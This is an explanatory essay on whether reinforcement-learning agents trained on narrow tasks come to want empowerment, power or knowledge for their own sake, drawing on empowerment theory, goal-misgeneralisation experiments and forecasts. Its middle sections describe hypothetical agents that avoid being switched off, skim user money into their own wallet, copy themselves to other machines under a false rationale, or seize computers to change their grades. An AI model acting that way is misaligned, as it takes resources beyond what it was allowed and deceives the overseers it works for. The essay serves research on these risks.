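# Do agents trained on narrow tasks come to want abstract things such as empowerment?

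## Empowerment, aesthetic criteria and what it means for an agent to pursue them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a number called the reward scores the result. A training algorithm then changes the agent to make behavior that led to high reward more likely. Engineers have trained agents this way to play video games, steer robot arms and write working code. Most such training is narrow, meaning that the reward measures only success at a specific task, such as how many coins the agent collects or how many software tests its code passes.

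Researchers disagree about what an agent trained on a narrow task ends up pursuing. It may pursue the task itself, or some feature of the training environment that happened to accompany success. A stranger possibility is that it comes to pursue something far more general, such as control over its own future or order in its surroundings, and keeps pursuing it even when nobody has set it a task. Much of the disagreement depends on what "pursue" means and on whether "control" and "order" can be defined exactly. Both can, though the exact definitions differ in places from the everyday meanings.

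### What the reward leaves open

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In a small maze, it could be a list with one action for each square. In a modern system, it is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the action for a given observation. Reward shapes the policy during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training ends, the agent acts on the policy it has learned, and the reward function no longer affects what it does.

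Their example is an agent that earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so no amount of this training can separate the two goals. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Going to the red objects would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it.

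Suppose the doors also always stood at junctions. An agent that headed for places with many routes onward would then have scored well too. "Go where there are many routes onward" is an abstract objective that makes sense in a maze, in a warehouse or on a computer network, whereas "reach the door" is a task-specific objective that can't be stated without mentioning the task.

If the reward cannot separate such candidates, something else in training has to. One possibility is regularisation, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty on some other property of the solution. A weight penalty discourages large or complex parameters. Entropy regularisation penalises predictable actions, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. Engineers who train language models often penalise distance from a reference policy, usually the model before that round of training. None of these terms refers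 to doors or the colour red, but each can favour one of two policies that earn the same reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further than Hubinger and colleagues. He argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognise trash, seek it and put it away, but does not make the agent want reward. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. But a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records a reply by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The reply is strongest for designs that consult a reward function, or a forecast of reward, each time they choose an action. If a policy acts without consulting either, its objective can still differ from the reward.

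The learned objective is what the trained agent's behaviour steers towards, both in training and outside it. This definition concerns only behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term for a goal that a system represents internally and uses to search among possible actions, and many trained networks may have no such goal. The behavioural definition can also be met trivially, because any object, such as the bottle cap in their example, maximises the objective "behave as this object behaves". Attributing an objective to an agent is therefore informative only if the objective predicts what the agent will do in situations it did not meet in training.

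### Ends and means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case she pursues them intrinsically, for themselves. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case she pursues them instrumentally, because they help her get something else. Her choice fits both explanations. If she were offered an equally healthy ice cream, though, she would switch to it only if she had been eating the vegetables for her health.

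The same ambiguity affects any agent that gathers resources or keeps its options open, because both help with nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying active and gaining resources. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example that making paperclips and exploring galaxies share many intermediate steps. It presents empowerment as a way to quantify such an all-purpose goal. Gaining control while working towards paperclips is not by itself evidence that an agent values control for its own sake.

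The distinction matters in practice, because an agent that values the means for its own sake may never reach the end. A small model by Marklund and colleagues shows how this can happen. An agent moves from a waiting state with reward 0, which takes a long time to leave, to a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step, then to a goal with a large reward, and then back to waiting. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round then takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, just under 1 per step. Now suppose the stepping stone is wrongly credited with a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward at the goal. Staying there appears to yield 5 per step, while the full round appears to yield about 1, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues have in mind rewards that designers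 infer from people's choices, but the arithmetic would be the same if the confusion arose inside the agent.

The terms "intrinsic motivation" and "intrinsic reward" can mislead here, because researchers use them for signals they deliberately build into an agent to make it explore, such as a bonus for novelty. If designers reward an agent for empowerment and training works, the agent will unsurprisingly pursue empowerment. The dispute is about whether an agent rewarded only for collecting coins will also come to pursue it.

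### Empowerment, in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) objected that designers have to write a new utility function, a rule for which situations to prefer, for every system and task, so they looked for one that would work everywhere. Players of the board game Othello do well to prefer positions that leave them more moves, people seek money, and chimpanzees with high status have more choice of mates. Klyubin and colleagues interpret all three as striving for situations in which one could do many different things if one wanted to.

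To make this exact they borrowed from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's next n actions as a message that it sends into the world, and what it senses n steps later as the message that comes back. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the later reading contains, on average, about which actions the agent took. That number depends on how the agent mixes its actions, so take the mixture that makes it as large as possible. The result is the capacity of the channel from actions to future states, and this is empowerment:

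E_n(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and S′ is the resulting state, as far as the agent can sense it. H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. The first entropy is large when many results are possible, and the second is large when chance rather than the agent determines which one occurs.

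Two buttons that each light a different lamp give an agent one bit of empowerment. If each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. A hundred buttons that all light the same lamp give the agent no empowerment.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment* that in a deterministic world the second entropy is zero, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. This is easy to compute by hand. For example, an agent on a square grid might have five actions, four moves and "stay", where a move into a wall leaves it in place. From open ground, it can reach 5 cells in one step. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so it can reach only 13. In n steps from open ground it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and it can reach fewer from a corner.

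| Position of the agent | Cells within 1 step | Empowerment | Cells within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a straight wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row has attracted particular interest. Once someone switches the agent off, none of its actions has any effect. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent that a predator has eaten the same way, and Salge and colleagues call the result a natural drive for death aversion. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids being switched off, even though the formula contains no term for survival.

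Empowerment counts only control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give an example in a companion paper, *Empowerment*: a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never sense the result, you will never know you have that control. In the grid experiments, an agent that can take five steps has 5.93 bits of empowerment on open ground. Near a box it cannot move, the figure falls as low as 5.86, because the box blocks some cells. Near a box it can push, the figure rises as high as 7.79, because the agent controls the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box, the value is 5.93 everywhere. Whether an agent has more empowerment in one place than another thus depends on what it can sense and how many steps ahead it looks.

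Empowerment also measures the control an agent could exert, whether or not it exerts any. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two hikers. One climbs to the peak and stays there, in control because every trail down is still available. The other exercises control by repeatedly walking down, taking a different trail each time. Klyubin's quantity describes the first kind of control, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment, while much recent work on agents that teach themselves skills maximises the second.

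A program that seeks potential empowerment can be very simple. The one in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) computes the five-step empowerment of each state it could enter next, moves to the state with the highest value, and breaks ties at random. A trained agent might behave similarly without doing this calculation. Salge and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that an agent actually computes empowerment, from a weak one, that it acts as if it did. They advance only the weak hypothesis for living organisms. The weak reading is also the natural one for a learned objective, since it concerns what the agent's behaviour steers towards.

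Does a position with high empowerment actually help with whatever task comes next? Salge and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of it: where the states form a finite list, the empowerment of a state guarantees a certain minimum ability to adapt to a reward drawn at random, provided that the draw favours no direction over another. Drop either condition and the guarantee fails. With continuous states, a state can have as much empowerment as one likes and give almost no help with a reward. The reason is not mysterious. Empowerment counts distinguishable futures, and a great many futures can differ from one another in ways that no task cares about. (A rival measure of power, which averages over randomly drawn goals, builds usefulness in from the start.)

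### Order and interest as objectives

Researchers have written aesthetic criteria as reward functions at least twice, and the two results are not interchangeable.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) defines the most beautiful of several comparable patterns as the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. A face close to the average of faces seen before takes few bits to encode, since the observer only has to store the deviations. He rewards the agent for interestingness rather than beauty. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes, and the reward is proportional to the number of bits the agent saves when it finds a better way to compress its past observations. For example, a learner that sees no pattern in a sequence of 1,000 digits alternating between 0 and 1 stores 1,000 bits. When it notices the alternation, it may need only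 20, so it is rewarded for the 980 it saved and gets no further reward from that sequence.

Compression progress explains two cases that simpler notions of curiosity get wrong. An agent sitting in the dark sees perfectly predictable data, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise sees data it can never predict. Both situations are boring because neither offers anything further to learn. Schmidhuber also asks why anyone should build in such a drive, given that a sufficiently general learner would discover curiosity by itself wherever it helped with its task. He answers that real agents have limited computing power and may wait a long time between rewards, so they benefit from having the drive from the beginning. Designers would therefore make curiosity an end in itself for the agent because it is a good means to the agent's other ends.

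*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) rewards order directly. It describes a scene as a collection of symbols, counts how often each symbol recurs, and sets the reward to the negative entropy of those counts. The more repetition in the description, the higher the reward. One such description lists the distances between pairs of objects along each axis. If three blocks sit in a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the entropy is 0.92 bits and the reward is −0.92. If the last block moves to position 4, the distances become 1, 3 and 4, which are all different, and the reward falls to −1.58. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when every distance is the same.

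Which patterns count as orderly depends on how the arrangement of objects is described. A reward based on straight-line distances between objects favours every kind of symmetry that Sancaktar and colleagues list, including rotations and reflections, but in practice it mostly leads to objects being clumped together. The researchers preferred to use distances along each axis, and a simulated robot arm that plans for this reward builds towers.

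An agent that came to pursue regularity would behave quite differently from one that came to pursue compression progress. A tidy arrangement earns regularity reward for as long as it lasts, so the first agent has a reason to maintain it and to stop others from disturbing it. The second agent stops making compression progress once it has understood the arrangement, so it moves on. Evidence that an agent "likes order" would have to distinguish between the two criteria.

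### Three claims in one question

Under these definitions, "agents come to want empowerment" can mean at least three claims of quite different strengths. Suppose the grid from earlier has a coin in one corner, and training has rewarded the agent for reaching coins.

The weakest claim is that the agent gains empowerment while doing its task. This is true when it starts in the corner opposite the coin, where its two-step empowerment rises from 2.58 to 3.70 bits as it crosses the open floor. But any competent agent would show the same rise, even one that cares only about coins, and this agent loses the gain when it reaches the coin.

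A stronger claim is that the agent seeks empowerment even when no task calls for it. An experimenter could test this by removing the coin and seeing whether the agent drifts to the middle and stays there. Salge and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis about living things, that "in absence of specific goals" they behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but add that the work so far does not settle it. Even a clear drift to the middle would leave the Alice problem unsolved. Salge and colleagues begin their paper by observing that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. That preference is reasonable for someone who expects bottles. Similarly, an agent that met one coin after another in training may wait in the middle because that is the best place to be when the next coin appears. To show that the agent pursues empowerment for its own sake, an experimenter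 would have to make it clear to the agent that no more coins are coming, and then see whether it still prefers the middle.

The third and strongest claim is that the agent gives up task success to get empowerment. An agent that maximises only empowerment will do this, because it won't seek out a state that people want, such as reaching the coin in the corner, if that state is low in empowerment. Salge and colleagues list this as a clear reason not to use such agents. A trained agent could have mixed objectives, however, and then its choice depends on how much it values empowerment relative to the task. Suppose that it values the coin at 1 and each bit of two-step empowerment, measured where it ends up, at w. The corner has 1.12 bits less empowerment than open ground, so the agent leaves the coin alone only if w is above about 0.9. Once the coin is gone, any positive w is enough to send it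 to the middle. An agent can therefore satisfy the second claim but not the third, and the same agent can come to satisfy the third if the coin becomes less valuable.

A missed coin proves little by itself, because an agent that never learned to enter corners would miss it too. The experimenter first has to show that the agent collects coins from corners when it would gain nothing by staying in the open.

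## The case that agents come to value power and knowledge for themselves

Familiar warnings about power-seeking AI treat power as a means. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the argument that if agents much more intelligent than people had flawed objectives, they would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over people. On that argument, an agent that wants coins seeks power only to the extent that power helps it get coins. Some writers think training can also make knowledge, resources or control goals in themselves, which the agent seeks even when they don't help it get anything else.

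### Turner's argument from reinforcement

Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, argued in 2024 that agents may well come to want power, though he denies that they will come to want reward. He expects people to set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, which will strengthen and generalise whatever behaviour gets tasks done. Many tasks involve gaining power. For example, an agent that runs experiments needs computing time, and one that earns money online has to hold some of it. The agent will therefore complete these tasks by seeking power, and training will repeatedly reinforce those power-seeking actions.

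The argument so far treats power as a means, but Turner's last premise is that the AI may come to value it as an end. He sees "a decent chance" that the strengthened circuits, meaning the parts of the network that produced those actions, favour power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit. If they do, the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute for a general assistant, but they can fail for an agent trained on a narrow task. An agent that only labels photographs has no power to gain, so there is no power-seeking for training to reinforce. An agent that collects coins in a small maze has almost none to gain. The argument applies to narrow training only where the task repeatedly requires something that would also be useful for other tasks. Writing software is a plausible case, since it may require passwords, computing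 time and permission to install things.

Turner supports the last step by arguing that two different motives lead to the same acts. An agent that gains power temporarily to finish its job and an agent that gains power for its own sake both take the power-seeking action, so reinforcing that action might strengthen either motive. This is the red doors problem again, and it is a real one. But it gives no reason to expect the worse motive more often than the better one, and Turner offers little reason to expect this beyond the repetition of the rewarded acts.

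Turner describes a mild and a dangerous version of the result. In the mild version, an agent reserves more computing time than it needs, just in case. It bargains so hard for revenue that it damages relationships, and it moves a little of the user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the wallet, each decision could pass for an honest mistake, and Turner calls the pattern closer to a statistical bias than to a design. In the dangerous version, the agent copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and explains that a backup will help it serve the user. Neither version requires a secret long-term plan, and the agent might even care about people.

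Turner compares this with flattery in chatbots. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and agreeing with the user often wins approval. On his hypothesis, training strengthens circuits that favour echoing the user's opinions as well as answering the question. The parallel supports part of his case, because it suggests how a behaviour rewarded in many conversations could become a general tendency. It doesn't show whether chatbots come to value flattery for itself, because a chatbot that flatters because it predicts approval would look the same as one that flatters for no further reason.

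*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a closer parallel, an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent still competently collected keys, most of which it no longer needed. The agent had been trained on one narrow task, and it kept pursuing a means to reward beyond the point where it was useful.

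Valuing keys is still very different from valuing power. Keys only open boxes, so the agent's behavior in the new setting shows a habit of collecting keys and no sign that it values useful things in general. The agent may never have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of boxes, since the comparison always had the same result in training.

Turner's argument leads him to predict that people will find it easier to steer agentic systems towards power than towards other goals. He also predicts that such systems will seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem part of any larger plan for gaining power. He expected both predictions to apply to systems built within three years, or by late 2027. He admits that they are vague, but would count their failure as at least some evidence against his argument.

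### What could break the tie

Breadth of training is the most obvious reason an agent might come to value power for itself. Suppose an engineer trains one agent on 20 kinds of task, with 1,000 episodes of each. A routine for opening boxes helps with only one kind of task, so training can strengthen it in at most 1,000 episodes. A routine for acquiring spare computing time might help with all 20, so training could strengthen it in 20,000. If the engineer trains the agent on a single kind of task, both routines get the same 1,000 episodes and the general one loses its advantage. Even with 20 kinds of task, the general routine gets 20,000 episodes only if the network shares it across all of them. The network could instead learn 20 separate habits of acquisition, each tied to its own task.

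Delayed rewards are another reason agents might come to value power and knowledge for themselves. Suppose an agent can pick up a tool at step 10 that helps it earn a reward at step 500. An agent that cares only about the reward has to forecast 490 steps ahead to see the tool's worth, or rely on a training algorithm that traces the credit back that far. An agent that already likes having tools picks it up without any forecast. Power and knowledge are good proxies for reward because of the instrumental incentives in Carlsmith's argument, and a proxy that responds within a few steps can conveniently guide an agent that can't see far ahead. Schmidhuber gave much the same reason for deliberately building curiosity into agents. Experiments on useful internal rewards provide evidence about whether the effect is real.

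Further training would correct an extreme case of such a liking, such as the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model that never leaves its stepping stone, because an agent that stops to enjoy its tools collects less reward. A milder liking can survive. The agent with mixed objectives skips the coin in the corner only if it values a bit of empowerment at more than about 0.9 of a coin. At 0.5 it collects every coin and, as long as its routes are equally direct, scores exactly as well as an agent that cares only about coins. Training on coins therefore does nothing to move that value from 0.5 to zero, or from zero to 0.5.

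Richard Ngo offers a more specific mechanism. He suggests that an agent's final goals will probably relate to what training rewarded, which will likely include curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources. He calls these convergent final goals, meaning things the agent comes to want for their own sake because they were useful across much of training.

*Value systematization* is named after the other stage, in which, as Ngo describes it, an agent comes to treat the several values it started with as instances of one simpler and broader value. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. His machine learning example is grokking, in which a neural network that keeps training after its error has stopped falling can come to generalise much better. The standard explanation is that deep learning is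 biased towards simple solutions, and weight penalties strengthen that bias. If the same holds for values, an agent that likes learning things, getting tools and stockpiling resources might end up with the single value of gaining power over the world.

Ngo writes that the same process could also lead to other values, including benevolence towards other agents and doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Simplicity alone doesn't favour power, and the result depends heavily on the values the agent starts with. Conservatism, Ngo's term for the tendency to preserve the values one already has, works against the process. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains do and so have less need to simplify their values.

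The part of the essay that matters most for agents with narrow tasks describes the opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources in general, and engineers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, the general value may fade and leave only the specific one. Ngo's account therefore predicts that long and varied training produces abstract values, and it gives a reason why later narrow training could remove them.

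Jacob Steinhardt, another machine-learning researcher, uses a thought experiment to explore when such drives would matter. Developers usually train agents by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time. But language models can also learn "in context", picking up new information and methods from the text in front of them while their parameters stay fixed. Steinhardt imagines an agent that does most of its learning in context, as a digital assistant that works for months might. The agent's behavior would then depend less on gradient descent and more on the drives it already had. He thinks this shift could come suddenly, because learning in context is fast, and that many agents will probably have a drive to gather information, depending on how developers train them.

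The argument is better at showing that drives would matter than at showing which ones an agent would have, but it does support the claim that agents come to value knowledge. In a 10-step episode, one step of exploration takes up a tenth of the agent's time. In a 10,000-step episode, 100 steps of exploration take up 1%, and the agent can use what it learns in the other 9,900. Long episodes therefore reward curiosity in almost any task. But an agent that explores only because it helps with the task would also explore in long episodes, and would stop once it had learned whatever the task required.

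### A forecast with wide margins

*What goals will AIs have?*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), lists six hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, an imagined system of around 2027 descended from today's language models and given a great deal of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, mostly in AI research. The list also appears as AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*. Agent-3 might pursue the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, a distorted version of either, or reward for its own sake. The fifth hypothesis, which includes valuing power and knowledge for themselves, is that it pursues "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals". The sixth covers everything else.

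The case for the fifth hypothesis resembles Turner's. Learning important things and accumulating resources are often useful, so Agent-3 might develop drives to do both. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so it might develop something like boredom. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite people as an example. Most people care more about reputation, careers and honesty than about their genetic fitness or their own reinforcement, presumably because pursuing those goals went along with reinforcement or fitness.

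Kokotajlo and colleagues offer one short objection to convergent goals in particular, which is that they are rather specific compared with all the other proxies. The objection is better than its brevity suggests, because very many things go along with reward in any given training set, and power and knowledge are only two of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an agent that spent its early training on video games and later finds a score counter in its office software distracting, because it learned to like making such numbers go up, even though doing so isn't useful in general.

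The objection is weaker when training is broader. If some blue doors are added to the mazes that had only red ones, an agent that likes red starts to lose reward. Each new environment removes some of the local proxies and leaves those that are useful nearly everywhere. A narrow task removes hardly any, so the objection applies in full there, because power is only one of many things the agent could come to value.

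Kokotajlo and two co-authors estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. They gave the fifth hypothesis 50%, 80% and 50%, but described themselves as extremely uncertain. These figures cover the score counter as well as power and knowledge, so they are only an upper limit on each author's credence in power and knowledge. One reader of the list doubted that the two belonged together. The three authors were generally more confident that Agent-3's goals would be a mixture. Each put at least 80% on "if-else" compromises, in which an agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and another otherwise. An example would be an agent that does its assigned task faithfully and accumulates power only when it has nothing else to do.

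### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution is the best-known example of a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want other things. In their behavioural empowerment hypothesis, Salge and colleagues propose that evolution gave living things a tendency to act as if they were maximising empowerment.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, builds on this. He argues that a long-lived animal's genetic legacy lies too far in the future for its brain to plan. If the brain's fastest rhythms run at about 100 cycles per second, then 32 years, or about a billion seconds, is roughly 100 billion cycles. But most ways of securing that legacy involve staying alive, learning and gaining influence, so evolution could give animals a drive for these more immediate goals. Cannell derives much of human motivation from empowerment, including curiosity, fun and the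 pursuit of status. He allows exceptions, above all sexual attraction, since a creature that wanted only empowerment would never mate. He wants to persuade designers to build AI that maximises people's empowerment instead of its own.

A reader of Cannell's essay pointed out that the link between status and empowerment can mean two things. People may have an innate desire for empowerment and learn during their lives that status helps them get it. Or they may have an innate desire for status, which evolved because status tended to bring empowerment and therefore more descendants. The reader accepts only the second, because people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this will increase their control over anything. Cannell replied that he had not claimed otherwise. On his view, a chimpanzee seeking status acts as if it were maximising empowerment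 because evolution produced various approximations to that drive, not because the chimpanzee has learned a concept of empowerment and is trying to satisfy it.

Even with this concession, human evolution supports the view that a selection process can turn means into ends, since people who seek status or knowledge often seem to want it for itself. But evolution seems to have given us a collection of fairly specific drives, each of which was correlated with empowerment in our ancestors' environment. An agent that acquired its drives in this way would want computing time and passwords, though it might be indifferent to a new source of control that none of its drives covered.

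The analogy is weaker still for narrow tasks. Each lineage evolved through many generations of changing weather, food, predators and rivals. A drive that helped in most of those conditions could spread even if it was useless in some. Training on a single task provides no comparable test. Perhaps the closest biological equivalent to a narrow task is the life of a bacterium that feeds on sugar. Klyubin and colleagues used this example because more sugar means longer survival and so more places the bacterium can reach. The bacterium behaves as if it sought options, but it is following sugar. It would presumably also follow a useless chemical that triggered the same sensor.

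Cannell cites 2020 work by Matusch, Ba and Hafner in which empowerment and related measures accounted for people's behavior in video games better than the reward did, even in games that displayed a score. That is striking if it holds up, but the players brought their curiosity and liking for control to the games rather than learning them there. Cannell's other examples, artificial agents that move to the middle of rooms and escape predators, don't show that agents come to value power by themselves, because their designers had built empowerment or something like it into the objective.

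Evolution also differs from the ordinary training of a narrow agent in that it shapes the starting point from which an animal learns over its lifetime. Such training produces a finished policy, which acts without learning anything more, so a general drive to learn would be of little use to it. The analogy with evolution is closer if Steinhardt is right about where agents' learning will take place, because training would then also shape a learner.

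### Gwern's objection, and how to test it

Gwern, replying to Turner, saw no difference between these "intrinsic" drives and the familiar instrumental ones. An agent that has to handle whatever tasks people give it should keep some savings and spare computing power, even if it can't say what it will use them for. People buy insurance for the same reason, though they usually turn out not to need it. Agents without such prudence would give up at the first unexpected cost, and nobody would want to use them. Gwern added that both of Turner's predictions already seemed true, and were what one would expect of any flexible, intelligent agent.

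A deeper part of the objection concerns what "intrinsic" could mean inside a machine. Deliberation can't go all the way down to individual neurons, so at some level any agent has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle contracts simply because it receives a signal, yet the movement still serves the person's purpose. Likewise, circuits that push a network to seek resources without taking a larger goal as input could still be carrying out an instrumental drive.

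Turner replied, according to another forum user's paraphrase, that this gets his claim backwards. In his view, the desire belongs to the whole agent, and the circuits are the machinery that makes it up, not little agents with their own desires. The circuits just seek power, rather than carrying out a broader plan in which power is a step. The exchange ended there.

Gwern is right that neither prediction separates the two accounts. An agent that treats power purely as a means would also be easy to steer towards it, and would also apply rules of thumb about keeping reserves in unfamiliar situations where no larger plan was visible. A different prediction might separate them. Another reader suggested that an agent for which gaining power had so often worked would tend to seek too much of it, which we could measure.

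Suppose an agent can buy a spare computer for 2 units, and having the spare saves it 20 units if its main computer fails. If the agent cares only about its task, it should buy the spare whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. Suppose a second agent has the same task but also values having another computer at 1 unit, whether or not the main one fails. It should buy whenever the chance is above 5%. At a 20% chance of failure, both agents should buy, and gwern's description fits both, but at 7% only the second should.

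The experimenter has to lower the price of the spare as well as reduce the chance of failure to zero. At a price of 2, neither agent would buy a spare it will never need, so the one with the intrinsic desire would pass the test. At 0.5, the agent that cares only about its task still declines, while the other one buys.

The agent might also be wrong about the risk. If it believes that computers fail 12% of the time, it will buy a spare even though the true rate is 7%, without wanting computers for their own sake. One test is whether it drops other precautions that serve only the task, such as saving its work every few minutes. If it stops saving its work because it accepts that nothing will fail, but still pays for a spare computer, the purchase is hard to explain as prudence.

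Even then, the agent may want computers rather than power in general, just as the agent in the boxes experiment wanted keys. To find out, the experimenter could offer it a kind of control that its training never included, such as authority over another team's budget. The agent must understand what the authority would let it do and know that the authority will never help with any task. If it still gives something up to get the authority, and does the same for other unfamiliar kinds of control, then it is better described as wanting power in general.

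## The case that goals stay tied to the training tasks

One reason to doubt that narrow training produces a desire for power is that each reward strengthens responses to particular features of the training task. If the agent was walking towards a coin when the reward arrived, training strengthens whatever parts of the network were responding to the coin, the wall behind it, or the right-hand side of the screen. On this view, because no reward measured empowerment, the agent should come to pursue the features that accompanied success, and should have little to pursue where none of them is present.

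The argument makes an abstract objective unlikely but not impossible. If the network contained a detector for places with many routes onward, and the detector was active before each reward, training would strengthen it too. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) expects agents to learn targets that were correlated with reward in training and were easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or supply feedback more often. Power might meet both conditions in some environments, but many less general targets will too.

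The reward, or a score that tracks it, is one general target that does accompany success in every task. Strictly speaking, "get a high score" is an abstract objective, because it doesn't refer to a particular task. The process just described could easily produce this objective, because making training more varied never separates the score from success. Kokotajlo and colleagues include reward-seeking among their six hypotheses about Agent-3, but Turner doubts that deep reinforcement learning produces agents that mainly want reward. A score-seeker might take over a computer to change its grade, but it would have no use for the computer once grading stopped. Experiments in mazes can't settle whether agents become score-seekers, because the agent's view of the maze doesn't show the reward itself. Answering that would require testing agents that can find out how people grade them, such as language-model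 agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

The early experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks in simple games. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

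Success rates can hide this, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which could be mistaken for a partly learned interest in coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent kept moving right after passing a coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

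A little variety in training changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level produced an agent that sought coins anywhere.

In another of the 2021 experiments, the reward was a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so the agent could not rely on a fixed position to find it. At test time, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

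The same paper's keys-and-boxes experiment, which seemed to show an agent valuing a means for its own sake, also gives some support to the narrower reading, because the agent seems to have been drawn to things that look like keys. In a corner of the screen, the game displays the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those while boxes were still unopened. An agent that valued keys for what they make possible would have no reason to chase pictures of keys it already had.

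### Habits without a goal

In a more radical version of the position, the agent has no single learned objective. Training strengthens particular responses in particular situations, and may produce a collection of habits, each tied to its own context. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand side" would then both be loose summaries of how the agent behaves in familiar levels.

Langosco and colleagues found one mismatch of the kind this view predicts. Their training method uses two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to go where the critic's estimates were highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it,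 but it went straight through in all 114 cases. The same training had produced a different substitute for the coin in each component. However, only the actor controls behaviour, and it consistently went right, so the mismatch doesn't show that the agent's behaviour lacked a consistent target.

Mapping where agents succeed gives better evidence that they learn habits tied to particular contexts. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top-left corner. They then tested each agent on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents did well with the cheese in some places and poorly in others, including isolated blind spots. Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" fully describes such an agent.

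Langosco and colleagues also use a formal method to separate goals from habits. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. The better explanation is the one that makes the path more probable. In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading reliably to the wrong square was goal-directed. The figure was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't be used to score the CoinRun agents.

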